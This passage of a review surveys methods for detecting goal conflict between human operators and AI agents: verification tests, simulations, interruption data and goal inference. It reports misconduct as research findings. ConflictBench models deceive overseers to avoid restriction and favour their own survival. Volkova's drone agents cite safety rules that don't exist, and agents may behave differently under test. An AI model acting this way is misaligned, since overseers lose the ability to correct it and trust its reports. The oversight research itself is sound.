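When the rules are unavailable, the operator can question the agent instead. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) proposes a kind of driving test for robots, with as few questions as possible. The test only has to establish whether the robot's behaviour is good enough by the human's standards, which is a more modest aim than learning its whole objective.

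They define that in terms of reward, a number that measures how much the human values each situation. For a given starting point *s*, let V\*(s) be the most reward that any behaviour could earn, and V(s) the reward that the robot's behaviour earns, both by the human's scoring. The robot is aligned to within ε if

V\*(s) − V(s) ≤ ε for every starting point *s*.

If ε is 0, the robot always does as well as possible.

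One of their examples is a small island on a grid. The human gives the green goal square 50 points, each white land square −1 and each blue water square −50. The robot has its own three weights, which the human can't see. These needn't match the human's, since a robot with weights of 100, −2 and −100 would behave the same way.

The method derives the questions from the human's own scoring. In each square, it compares the best action with each inferior one by counting the kinds of square that the robot can expect to cross afterwards. Suppose the best route crosses four white squares, and a rival route of the same length crosses three white squares and one blue. Leaving aside the discount that the method applies to later squares, the best route wins whenever

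weight of white > weight of blue.

The human's weights satisfy this, because −1 is greater than −50. A robot whose weights satisfy all the inequalities obtained this way will choose only actions that the human also considers best. Most of the inequalities are redundant, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, removes them. On the island, the two remaining questions are whether the robot would rather finish at the green square than visit more white ones, and whether it would rather cross land than water.

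The inequalities must be strict. Otherwise, a robot with a weight of zero for everything would satisfy them, even though it would score the human's favourite route the same as every other option.

One such question for the search robot might be whether it would choose to return without identifying the target or to identify it and run out of power in the field. The robot's answer would reveal the conflict before anyone drove it.

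Brown and colleagues also tried the method on simulated driving, where a person can't easily write down a score for every situation. Instead, the human chooses between pairs of trajectories, and an algorithm uses the choices to estimate the human's scoring and compose a test. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every robot correctly, and one of them needed only six questions, selected from 100 comparisons. In a small pilot study with real people's preferences, the test classified 72 per cent of the robots correctly.

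A robot's answers about what it prefers are more useful for finding a conflict than its actions. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible from actions alone, because a robot that does the right thing in a given grid square might do something else there next time. Still, one action-based test, which asked the robot for its moves along a few carefully chosen routes, was almost perfectly accurate on random grids.

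They also prove that two questions can be enough to verify a robot across an infinite family of environments with the same scoring. This is less practical than it sounds, because the tester must be able to construct any environment, and each "question" must reveal everything the robot would do in one of them.

The proofs assume that the robot acts rationally on some objective and that it weighs the same features as the human. The second assumption is easy to violate without noticing. If the operator's questions vary only the target and the time, they will never reveal that a robot also weighs its battery charge. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be very complex, that robots can sometimes detect a missing feature and ask about it, and that an approximate test still has some value.

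Passing the test also doesn't rule out goal conflict in a team, because the test compares the robot with one person's preferences and a second operator may want something else. A failed test doesn't prove conflict either. Satisfying the inequalities is sufficient for alignment but not necessary, so a robot can fail one and still do what the human considers best. Even a real difference in objectives may never get in anyone's way during the team's task.

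### Can an agent pass the test and still have another objective?

Robot researchers have since adopted the idea in a looser form. The thesis *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences* (2024) sends a robot trained on human demonstrations through unfamiliar simulated environments and measures the distance between its path and the path a human demonstrated there. The paths matched closely. A close match is useful if the operator cares about the path, but two robots with different objectives can take the same path.

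A more serious difficulty arises if the agent behaves differently during testing. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares alignment tests with software conformance tests, which check a program's outputs against a specification only for the inputs tried. The paper proves that if an agent adapts to the test setting, good behaviour in a finite test doesn't identify its underlying objective. More questions of the same type may not help, because two objectives can agree throughout the test setting and differ elsewhere. This undermines Brown and colleagues' assumption that the robot's answers and its later actions come from the same objective.

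*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that checking systems against formal specifications quickly becomes computationally hard in general, so a universal procedure for certifying alignment is unlikely. But these are worst-case results, and according to the paper, narrow properties of restricted systems may be easy to verify, such as whether an agent keeps to a list of approved actions. Test questions are therefore a reasonable choice for a search robot with a handful of features and no way to recognise a test, but a poor one for a general-purpose language-model agent.

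### Rehearsing with a simulated drone team

A rehearsal runs the agent in a simulation and records what it does. Volkova's *Simulating Human–AI–Environment Interactions for Identifying AI Misalignment Risks and AI Mission Readiness* describes a 2026 testbed for drone missions in which three language-model agents share a reconnaissance flight. The Pilot flies the drone, the Navigator handles route constraints, and the Photographer must get the required images. Each agent has its own objective, which can conflict with the team's, and the simulation logs every event for review.

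Volkova compares pairs of conditions that differ in a single factor. Each factor describes the agents (such as their autonomy), the human operator (such as expertise, vigilance and trust in the AI) or the environment (such as fuel and communications). A scoring procedure finds risky events in the log, weights them by severity and sorts them into ten categories.

The first results, with the language model Gemma-4, are limited, as only three of the 22 tested cells (apparently pairs of one factor and one risk) reached significance testing. Fuel level reduced the risk of missed anomalies by 160.7 per cent and increased the risk of inadequate supervision by 54.7 per cent. Communication status reduced inadequate supervision by 8 per cent. A risk can't fall by more than 100 per cent of its starting level, so the 160.7 per cent must be relative to something else, which makes the size of that effect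 hard to judge.

Volkova concludes that no single factor protects against every failure, because autonomy, safety alignment, fuel and operator expertise each reduced one of these two risks and increased the other. Only fuel had a statistically significant effect on both risks, so the other three reversals could be chance.

The two patterns of failure that Volkova describes are more informative. In *over-optimization*, agents choose an efficient but unsafe route and disregard the Navigator's constraints. In *passive-aggressive compliance*, agents follow the agreed route but position themselves so that a teammate can't achieve its objective, sometimes citing safety rules that don't exist. Checking only the drone's route would miss this second pattern, even if the Photographer didn't get its pictures. Volkova emphasises that nobody programmed the agents to be adversarial, but the designers did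 give them objectives that could conflict. The patterns therefore show what agents may do once there is a conflict, but are little evidence of how often one would arise in a real drone team.

### Scripted emergencies

*ConflictBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in 150 scenarios, which are short interactive text stories where the model acts as an AI system with a job to do. In 51 of them, the model can save people only by destroying itself. In one, pressure is rising in a factory with workers inside, and the model can prevent an explosion only by diverting power, which will permanently wreck the AI system. Another 47 scenarios set the model's task against people's welfare, for example when factories and homes need the same electricity. In the remaining 52, the model can deceive its overseers to avoid being restricted or replaced.

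The model reads a description, writes out its reasoning and chooses an action, up to about seven times. Saving the people takes several steps, such as checking a barrier, releasing a safety lock and steering into it. Zhao and colleagues report two scores. *Task success* is the share of stories that end well for the people. *Alignment success* also credits a model that tried to help but planned badly. GPT-5 judges whether the model was trying to help.

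The table shows alignment success, in per cent, in the text-only version. The last column gives each model's score on PacifAIst, the older set of single questions from which Zhao and colleagues developed their stories.

| Model | Own survival against human safety | Task against human welfare | Deceiving overseers | All stories | Single questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 74 | 52 | 70 | 85 |
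| GPT-4o | 80 | 72 | 42 | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen-Plus | 90 | 68 | 29 | 62 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78 | 64 | 31 | 58 | 89 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 84 | 70 | 17 | 57 | 89 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 82 | 60 | 29 | 57 | 89 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75 | 40 | 27 | 47 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 51 | 10 | 47 | 85 |

The models did well when people were in immediate danger and badly when the models could quietly deceive their overseers. GPT-4o-mini often pursued the right goal but failed to achieve it, with an alignment success of 47 per cent and a task success of only 35 per cent. In another version, five of the models also saw short video clips of the scene. This raised GPT-5's average alignment score from 70 to 76 per cent and made little difference to the other four.

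Zhao and colleagues then sent three more messages to models that had chosen to save people rather than protect themselves. Each message described the damage to the system in more drastic terms, and after each one the model could reverse its decision. GPT-4o did so in 8 per cent of cases with text alone and 45 per cent with video. For GPT-5, the figures were 40 and 49 per cent respectively. A model's first choice is therefore a poor guide to what it will do later, which makes any check that consists of a few questions less reliable.

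Some of the other findings need more caution. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, judged alignment and scored highest. Bias in its judging probably doesn't explain its whole lead, because the judge agreed with human labels on 89 of 100 sampled runs and GPT-5 also had the highest task success, which depends only on how the story ends. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

Zhao and colleagues also report that alignment failures occur on average at step 5.28, and infer that models drift into them under pressure. But that figure is the average length of the failed runs. The instructions for writing the scenarios make self-preservation the default ending, so a model that looks around until its turns run out counts as a late failure even though it never drifted.

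The same instructions require exactly two endings, neither of them good for both sides, and extreme pressure to choose. This makes the results easy to score, but it rules out a plan that satisfies everyone, which a good teammate would look for first. The stories added the forced choice and the pressure as well as the extra turns, so any of these could have contributed to the fall from about 90 per cent on single questions to about 60 per cent in the stories.

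### Simulated operators and real ones

ConflictBench has no operator supervising the model, so it can't show whether one would notice the conflict or manage to override the model. Volkova's testbed includes a simulated operator whose vigilance and trust can be adjusted. Other researchers have measured how closely such simulated operators resemble people.

*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,000 conversations between an AI agent and a simulated person, and on a repeat of the set-up with 290 real people. The two sides' goals only partly overlapped. In some conversations, a job candidate negotiated salary and starting date with an AI hiring manager. In others, the AI had a motive to hide something, for example when it was a sales agent and knew the product didn't suit the customer. In the simulations, the person's personality influenced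 the outcome about as much as the AI's design did. With real people, the AI's design mattered much more, above all whether it sometimes revealed its reasoning.

The mix of personalities may explain part of this difference. Half of the simulated people were disagreeable by design, but only 25 of the 290 real participants were disagreeable, so personality had less chance to affect the results with real people. Even so, a designer who relied on the simulations would have underestimated how strongly people react to seeing an AI's reasoning.

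Simulated users are also too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The models volunteered more information at the start and objected less often when the conversation went wrong. This is a serious fault in a rehearsal meant to reveal goal conflict, because an operator's objection is often the first sign of one. If the simulated operator doesn't object when the robot turns for home, the conflict won't appear in the log.

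The choice of simulator affects the result too. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate on customer-service tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Compared with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, and led to different kinds of failure.

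These comparisons concern conversations about jobs and purchases, and a simulated drone operator may be more or less realistic. But the designer decides how vigilant a simulated operator is. In Pizziol and colleagues' experiment, seven of nine pilots failed to notice that their aircraft was climbing towards another one, even though they had just practised for exactly this situation. Anyone simulating the experiment on a computer would have had no reason to set the pilots' vigilance that low.

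## Which behaviour reveals a conflict while the team is working?

If no check exposes a conflict beforehand, it has to be detected from what people and agents do while they work. A behavioural signal is an observable action, message or bodily measure that is more likely when there is a conflict than when there isn't. For example, the search robot's operator might take over the steering, stare at the camera picture or send the same command three times. People also do these things for other reasons, and the more often they do, the less useful the signal is.

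Suppose, with invented figures, that 2 per cent of the turns in a coding session involve a goal conflict. A turn is one request from the user and everything the agent does in response. The user interrupts the agent in 60 per cent of the turns with a conflict and in 4 per cent of the rest. The share of all turns with an interruption is then

0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.04 = 0.051.

Interruptions are 15 times as likely during a conflict, but only 23 per cent of them (0.012 out of 0.051) occur in turns with a conflict. A monitor that treated every interruption as a goal conflict would therefore be wrong more than three times out of four.

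### Interruptions and corrections

An override is the most direct signal, because the operator is visibly acting against the agent. Most of the field data comes from coding agents, whose software logs every message and command. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with several agents from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. It used a language model to find pushback, meaning messages in which the user corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure.

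| Behaviour in Claude Code sessions | Share of turns | Data |
|---|---|---|
| New users interrupt the agent | about 5% | Anthropic |
| Experienced users interrupt the agent | about 9% | Anthropic |
| Users interrupt the agent | 4.5% | Baumann and colleagues |
| Users push back after the agent has finished | 45.7% | Baumann and colleagues |

In SWE-chat, users interrupted or pushed back in about half of all turns. Yet a language model rated 87.5 per cent of the sessions at least 50 out of 100 for success. Most of the pushback is therefore probably ordinary revision, in which the user and the agent work towards the same result over several attempts.

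Users interrupt agents for different reasons. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users also stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone (7 per cent), wanted to take the next step themselves (7 per cent) or had changed their requirements (5 per cent). Some of the corrections may stem from a goal conflict, but the researchers couldn't check because privacy rules prevented them from reading the sessions.

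Developers describe their own behaviour differently. In the exploratory study *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), they reported intervening mainly when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task, which sounds much more like goal conflict. The two findings could both be true if developers remember the departures that mattered to them and forget the many times they stopped an agent because it was slow.

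Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for the causes of developers' complaints. A language model extracted 29,896 apparent breakdowns, and a second pass kept 16,118. In some of the discarded cases, the language model disapproved of what the agent had done, but the developer had shown no dissatisfaction. A monitor that reads conversations can easily raise false alarms of this kind.

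The model then assigned causes to the remaining episodes, sometimes more than one to an episode:

| Apparent cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36% |
| The log did not reveal the cause | 27% |
| The request was vague or inconsistent | 15% |
| The agent acted before gathering enough information | 11% |
| The agent went beyond the request | 9% |
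| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4% |
| The agent's default habits overrode an explicit preference | 2% |

Going beyond the request and following default habits are the categories that come closest to the agent having an objective of its own. In one pattern, developers asked for minimal code and agents added checks for data that had already been validated. But the largest category is a catch-all that could include both conflicts and plain mistakes. Causes were also hard to judge, with two human annotators agreeing on them in 65 per cent of a sample and the model matching the humans' final answer in 72 per cent. Complaints are therefore more reliable for detecting that something went wrong than for identifying what it was.

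Looking only at complaints also misses every developer who fixes the problem without comment. The SWE-chat data shows some of these silent overrides because it links each session to the code the developer eventually saved. Only 59 per cent of the code that agents wrote survived, and developers dropped about 30 per cent. Again, they may not have disagreed with the agent, for example if the code was an experiment or their plans had changed.

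People may also reject help from automation that shares their goal. Suppose an air traffic controller wants to keep two aircraft apart by turning one, and a computer suggests a climb that would work equally well. If the controller rejects the suggestion, the disagreement is only about the method. A monitor that counts rejections would not distinguish this controller from one who wants a different outcome.

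### Gaze and heart rate

An override can reveal a conflict only once the operator acts. Bodily measures run continuously and may show that an operator has stopped taking in information.

Tessier and Dehais had each operator wear an eye-tracker and a heart monitor while supervising a ground robot from a distance. The robot found its own way around obstacles and searched for targets. When it detected one, the operator was prompted by a message to take manual control and identify it. Nine of the 13 operators missed all the on-screen signs that the robot was going home.

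The researchers combined five measures into an estimate of attentional tunnelling:

1. Three gaze measures gave a score for *focus*. They were the share of time spent looking at the camera picture, the number of screen areas the operator looked at within a set period, and the number of switches between areas.
2. Heart rate and its standard deviation gave a score for *cardiac stress*.
3. Rules written by experts combined the two scores into the tunnelling estimate, which they converted into a green, yellow or red alert level.

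The rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the focus is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. This avoids a sharp cutoff where one extra glance would change the result.

The article illustrates its results with two operators. The reading for the operator who noticed the conflict rose before the conflict began and fell after it ended. The other operator never understood the conflict, and their reading also rose to red during manual piloting but stayed there until the end of the mission. The estimate therefore matched what the experimenters had observed, but it would have given the same reading for both operators when the conflict began. Tessier and Dehais give no accuracy figure for the whole group, so we don't know how often the estimate would have been wrong.

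An operator may stare at a difficult target, or have a raised heart rate from effort or excitement, without any conflict. Tessier and Dehais therefore want to combine the operator's state with the machine's state and the commands passing between them. In their experiment, the machine's state and the commands were enough to find the conflict, because the robot's software had started the return to base and was still receiving commands to go elsewhere. The bodily measures could also help show whether the operator was likely to notice an alarm, which matters when choosing a warning. In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the camera picture with a message.

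### Hesitation and brain activity

Hesitation may show that an operator doubts the agent. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) studied how people respond to misleading AI advice given at different speeds. Seventeen participants in virtual-reality headsets watched a simulated drone flight over dark terrain. When an object came into view, they had 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. A marker over the object turned red or blue to show the AI's advice, and participants knew that the AI could be wrong.

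The fast AI gave its opinion at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. The slow AI was right 90 per cent of the time but took between about 0.9 and 1.6 seconds. Participants' accuracy depended heavily on the advice:

| | Fast AI | Slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Accuracy of the brain-signal classifier when the AI was wrong | 70.1% | 75.8% |

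Baker and colleagues conclude that people complied with the fast AI before they had judged the object. They think the slow AI contradicted an opinion people had already formed, which made them hesitate. A simpler explanation for at least part of the difference is that participants could answer before the slow advice arrived. The slow AI was also more accurate, which gave people another reason to treat it differently. People might also hesitate because a picture is dark, with or without an AI.

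The classifier in the table's last row used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. For each object, it calculated how the signals from 16 electrodes varied together, and it learned which patterns went with targets. When the AI was wrong, the classifier identified the object more accurately than the participants did. Their brain activity apparently contained information about the object that their answers didn't reflect. This method could one day help detect when an operator goes along with an agent despite perceiving something different.

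The researchers then simulated teams by combining the participants' separate recordings. Adding the brain signals to people's answers raised the accuracy of eight-person teams misled by the fast AI from 74 to 82 per cent. For four-person teams misled by the slow AI, accuracy rose from 86 to 93 per cent.

Several details make these results less certain. For each person, the software selected the part of the session and the response-time limit that made brain patterns easiest to separate, which may make the classifier look more accurate than it is. The paper also describes the workload inconsistently, as high in every block in one place and low in half the blocks in another. Each EEG sample ended 0.8 seconds after the marker appeared. If the marker appeared before it took on the AI's colour, as the description of the slow AI suggests, these samples can't contain a reaction to the slow advice.

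The classifier was meant to detect targets. The person and the AI shared the goal of identifying the object correctly, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that EEG can detect a conflict between goals.

### Struggles over the controls

Other signals appear only when we look at both members together. Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues (2022), in *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming*, describe a hypothetical struggle between an operator and a rescue drone over the drone's altitude:

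1. The drone flies close to a river to get better pictures of the bank.
2. Sunlight reflected from the water disturbs its sensors, and its altitude suddenly fluctuates. This triggers a safety procedure that lands the drone wherever it happens to be.
3. The operator sees that it is about to land in the river and orders it to climb.
4. The drone's autonomous control resumes, the sensors fail again, and the cycle repeats.

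Cleland-Huang and colleagues argue that the person or the machine must be able to detect such cycles and break them. Their simplest remedy is to restrict the drone's autonomy until the operator restores it. They don't specify a detection rule or report testing one.

A basic rule would need only a log of who gave each command, which control it affected and in which direction. The software could count a reversal whenever one member's command undoes the other's within a short time. The sequence "drone descends, operator climbs, drone descends, operator climbs" contains three reversals, which might be enough to trigger an alarm.

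Counting reversals reveals conflict better than counting how often control changes hands. In the search-robot mission, the operator was supposed to take over at every target and then give control back, so frequent exchanges were part of the plan. Reversals can be harmless too, as when a person and an autopilot make small, opposite corrections in gusty wind, so the rule would have to ignore small movements.

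Waiting for a pattern also takes time. With one command every ten seconds, the third reversal comes 30 seconds after the drone first starts to descend, when it may already be in the water. Cleland-Huang and colleagues point out that machines act faster than people and so will often win such a struggle.

The Boeing 737 Max crashes are a real example. Nobody had designed the automatic system to detect that it and the pilots were pushing the nose in opposite directions. Simultaneous opposing inputs can give an earlier warning than a repeated cycle, because software can compare their directions immediately. However, an operator may also briefly resist a moving control out of surprise or habit, so the opposition would have to last long enough to rule this out.

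In both the river example and the crashes, bad sensor data started the struggle. Reversals and opposing forces are good evidence that two members are blocking each other, but we can't tell from them whether the members would still disagree if both had correct information.

### Repeated instructions and unanswered questions

When an operator works with an agent through messages, having to repeat an instruction is the closest equivalent to a struggle over the controls. Tang and colleagues found that some agents kept asking for confirmation, or marking tasks as done without approval, after developers had repeatedly told them not to. A session was also more likely to contain a breakdown if the previous session in the same project had contained one (52 per cent, compared with 34 per cent otherwise).

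When a developer has to repeat a request, a random slip is a less likely explanation, but the agent may have lost the earlier instruction. In some episodes, agents returned to an old design or deleted a file that the developer had asked them to keep. A reminder should fix a memory problem for as long as the agent retains it. If the agent still does the opposite while the instruction is in its context, a competing objective becomes more plausible. A developer can also end up repeating a request because a fault in the project persists, even though the agent is trying to do what was asked.

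A change in who informs whom may also signal a conflict. In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' rescue system, when a drone's detection of a victim is uncertain, the drone asks the operator to look at the video. If nobody answers within the waiting period, the system logs the lack of response and lets the drone decide. A growing number of unanswered requests could mean that the operator has stopped relying on the drone, but it could equally mean that the operator is busy, the connection has failed or the drone asks too often.

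An agent's silence may also indicate a conflict. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65 per cent of developers wanted agents to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted them to do so when instructions were ambiguous. An agent that carries on without checking in at such a point may be making a decision that its operator wanted to make.

Reports disagree on how often coding agents ask for clarification. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more often than people interrupt it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude Code asking in only about 3 per cent of turns. Their volunteers may work differently from the average user. Researchers can't tell whether an agent has become unusually quiet until they know how often it normally asks in that particular team.

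Organisations could collect many of these signals in one place. LaPosta's *Conflict as Telemetry for Illegible AI* proposes treating recurring conflict around an agent's work as an early warning for management. Teams would watch for repeated escalations, reversals, requests for exceptions, rework and cycles of blame, which LaPosta takes to show that nobody can reconstruct how decisions were made or tell who is responsible for them.

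The procedure has four steps. A team maps the chain of decisions across people, tools and models, probes it for missing explanations, traces each gap to a specific owner, and then updates its instructions, tests and review rules. LaPosta also defines failure, which is unusual for a management method. The procedure has failed for a piece of work if the time needed to explain an incident hasn't fallen by 30 per cent after two rounds.

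This proposal has no supporting data and concerns responsibility more than goals. LaPosta also expects it to work worst when conflict comes from scarce resources, personal friction or outside constraints. Scarce resources are a common source of goal conflict, as when two agents need the same engine thrust. Someone using the method might therefore record such a conflict accurately but look for its cause in the wrong place.

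### When nobody intervenes

A team without overrides may be in agreement. At Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled. Anthropic takes this as a sign that staff gave the agent more autonomy and got better results, which is reasonable because people had less to correct.

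But people also fail to intervene because they aren't paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. They rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they weren't uncritical in general. Most individual actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of inattention. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers and secretly replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

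Anthropic was promoting an automatic check that replaces these requests. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and developers might be more careful with their own projects. Even so, the decline over a session suggests that people pay less attention as they receive more requests, and an inattentive operator could approve every step of an agent whose goal conflicts with theirs.

How people supervise an agent also affects how often they override it. In Anthropic's autonomy study, new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users rejected fewer actions because they saw fewer requests, but they interrupted the agent more often. Counting only rejections or only interruptions would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether they had become more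 trusting.

The third possibility is resignation, in which the operator disagrees with the agent but has stopped trying to change what it does. LaPosta includes "Passive Burnout" and "False Compliance" among the patterns managers should look for, but does not measure how common they are. An operator may give up because earlier overrides had no effect or because explaining the problem takes longer than repairing the result. The log then looks the same as if the operator were satisfied.

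A planted request like Anthropic's can expose inattention, but a resigned operator might approve it too. Asking operators about a recent approval would distinguish the two better. Resigned operators, unlike inattentive ones, can describe what they approved and say what they would have preferred, provided they feel free to admit that they approved something they disagreed with.

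## Can a team member's goal be inferred from its actions?

An interruption or a struggle over the controls can show that something is wrong without showing which goals are involved. Goal inference estimates a team member's goal from its actions, usually by finding the goal that would make those actions sensible. It might also give an earlier warning than an override, because an agent's first few actions may point to an unwanted goal before its operator notices anything wrong.

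### Updating a list of goals

Goal inference needs a list of possible goals, a starting probability for each (the *prior*) and a model of how a member with each goal would act. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal in the light of the actions:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each result by the sum of them all makes the probabilities add up to 1.

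Suppose a drone is either searching for targets or saving its battery, and the prior for saving the battery is 0.1. The drone takes a step towards base. A drone saving its battery would do this with probability 0.7, and a searching drone would do it with probability 0.2, because the search sometimes leads that way. Multiplying each prior by the probability of the step gives 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 for saving the battery and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for searching. The probability that the drone is saving its battery therefore rises to 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.18) = 0.28, which becomes the prior for the next step. If the drone keeps heading for base, the probability is 0.58 after two steps, 0.83 after three and 0.94 after four.

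A monitor that raises an alarm at 0.8 would do so at the third step, or at the fifth with a prior of 0.01. A higher prior therefore gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The calculation also treats each step as independent evidence. If a search lane runs towards base, the drone will take many steps towards base for a single reason, and the probability will rise much too fast.

The figures of 0.7 and 0.2 have to come from somewhere. The usual source is a model of *noisily rational* choice, in which a member tends to pick the actions that serve its goal best but sometimes picks others:

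P(action | goal) ∝ e^(β × value of the action for that goal).

An action's value is higher the less effort the member needs to reach the goal after taking it. The parameter β measures how reliably the member picks good actions. If one of two actions has a value one unit higher, the member picks it half the time when β is 0, 62 per cent when β is 0.5 and 88 per cent when β is 2. The member always has some chance of picking a poor action, so a single detour doesn't rule a goal out.

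### How closely this matches human judgement

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared this procedure with how people judge goals. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through small mazes with three goals marked A, B and C. The animation paused at certain points, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

Participants considered what the dot could have done instead. In some mazes, a wall stood between the dot and the goals, and a gap in the wall gave a shortcut to B. When the dot went around the wall despite the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B. When the wall had no gap, they rated A and B about equally likely after the same detour, since the dot had to go around the wall to reach either goal.

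In a second experiment, participants saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. Baker and colleagues correlated both sets of ratings with the predictions of four models:

| Model | Judging the present goal | Judging an earlier goal |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| One fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 |
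| The goal is whatever the last move pointed to | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple last-move rule did nearly as well as the best model. It failed mainly where the latest moves suited two goals equally and only the earlier path distinguished them. The correlations measure how well the models reproduce people's judgements, not whether those judgements are right. The possible goals were also marked with capital letters, which people watching a real drone wouldn't see.

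Allowing for a change of goal matters a great deal in a team, where a robot may search properly for an hour and then head home. Suppose the drone has taken ten steps away from base, each four times as likely if it is searching. If the model assumes a fixed goal, the drone must take 13 steps back towards base before saving the battery becomes the likelier explanation. If the model allows a 5 per cent chance of a switch before each step, two steps are enough. Allowing for switches also makes the estimate less stable, since the first step towards base raises the probability that the drone is saving the battery from about 2 to 20 per cent.

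### Letting a planner do the work

Calculating the value of every action is feasible in a small maze but slow in a larger task. Ramírez and Geffner (2010), in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to use ordinary planning software instead. For each goal, the planner finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the cost of the former minus the cost of the latter, then

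P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)).

A goal scores badly if the observed actions are an expensive way of reaching it, and well if avoiding them would have been expensive.

In their example, a walker crosses an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals. A straight step costs 1 and a diagonal step about 1.4. After six steps, reaching goal A by the observed path costs 11.2 in total, compared with 8.1 by the best other route, so Δ is about 3.2. For goal C, Δ is only 0.8. With β set to 1, the observed path has a probability of 0.04 under A and 0.30 under C. Later steps make D likely too, and by step 11 only E remains, the walker's actual destination. An earlier version of the method accepted a goal only if the observed actions were part of an optimal plan for reaching it. It would have rejected all six goals, because the walker's path wasn't the shortest route to any of them.

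Ramírez and Geffner tested the method in six simulated domains, including a kitchen and a set of lettered blocks that could spell any of 20 words. When half of the actions were visible and the planner found optimal plans, the real goal was always among those ranked most likely. With a tenth of the actions visible, it was among them in 75 to 100 per cent of problems, depending on the domain, but in the blocks task an average of six words tied for most likely. Optimal planning for the blocks task took 20 minutes or more per problem on the computers of the time. A faster, approximate planner took less than a minute, but with half of the actions visible it ranked the right word first in only 54 per cent of problems.

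These results are a fair guide to how early the recogniser can infer an agent's goal from its actions, provided the agent plans much as the recogniser does. The test actions all came from plans for the hidden goals, so the results are weak evidence about how well it would infer the goals of a person, or of an agent with its own habits.

### Learning how a goal looks in practice

*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives an example of such a habit. A person leaves home for either a grocery to the north-east or a workplace to the south-east. The grocery can be reached equally quickly by going north first or east first, but this person always goes north first, through a park. One morning the person walks east. A recogniser that assumes only efficient behaviour assigns both destinations the same probability, whereas somebody who knows the person's habit will guess the workplace.

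GRAIL learns these habits from recordings of members pursuing each possible goal. For each goal, it trains a policy, or rule for choosing actions, to imitate the recordings for that goal. When a new member acts, GRAIL compares its actions with the ones each policy would have chosen, and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference. This step is fast because it requires no planning.

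Elhadad and colleagues trained the policies in three ways. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions directly. GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the recordings. They mainly compared these methods with GRAQL, which learns by trial and error how an efficient member would pursue each goal. The table gives F1 scores for a grid with six possible goals and the first 30 per cent of each path visible. F1 combines missed and false identifications on a scale from 0 to 1.

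| Behaviour | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Shortest paths with needless turns | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

In a two-goal version of the park example, all three imitators scored 1.0, while GRAQL scored between 0.3 and 0.5. When there were six goals and only a tenth of a path was visible, no method scored above 0.6 on either kind of behaviour.

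The comparison favours GRAIL because its policies were trained on the same quirks that appeared in the test, while GRAQL's were not. GRAIL is designed to learn such quirks, though, and cloning needed only seven demonstrations per goal in the grid. But Elhadad and colleagues used synthetic behaviour in simulations, and real habits may be much less regular than turning left and right before every step.

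A bigger obstacle for conflict detection is the need for demonstrations of each goal. Developers can record a drone searching or flying home, but they are unlikely to have recordings of an agent pursuing a goal that nobody expected it to have.

### When the true goal isn't on the list

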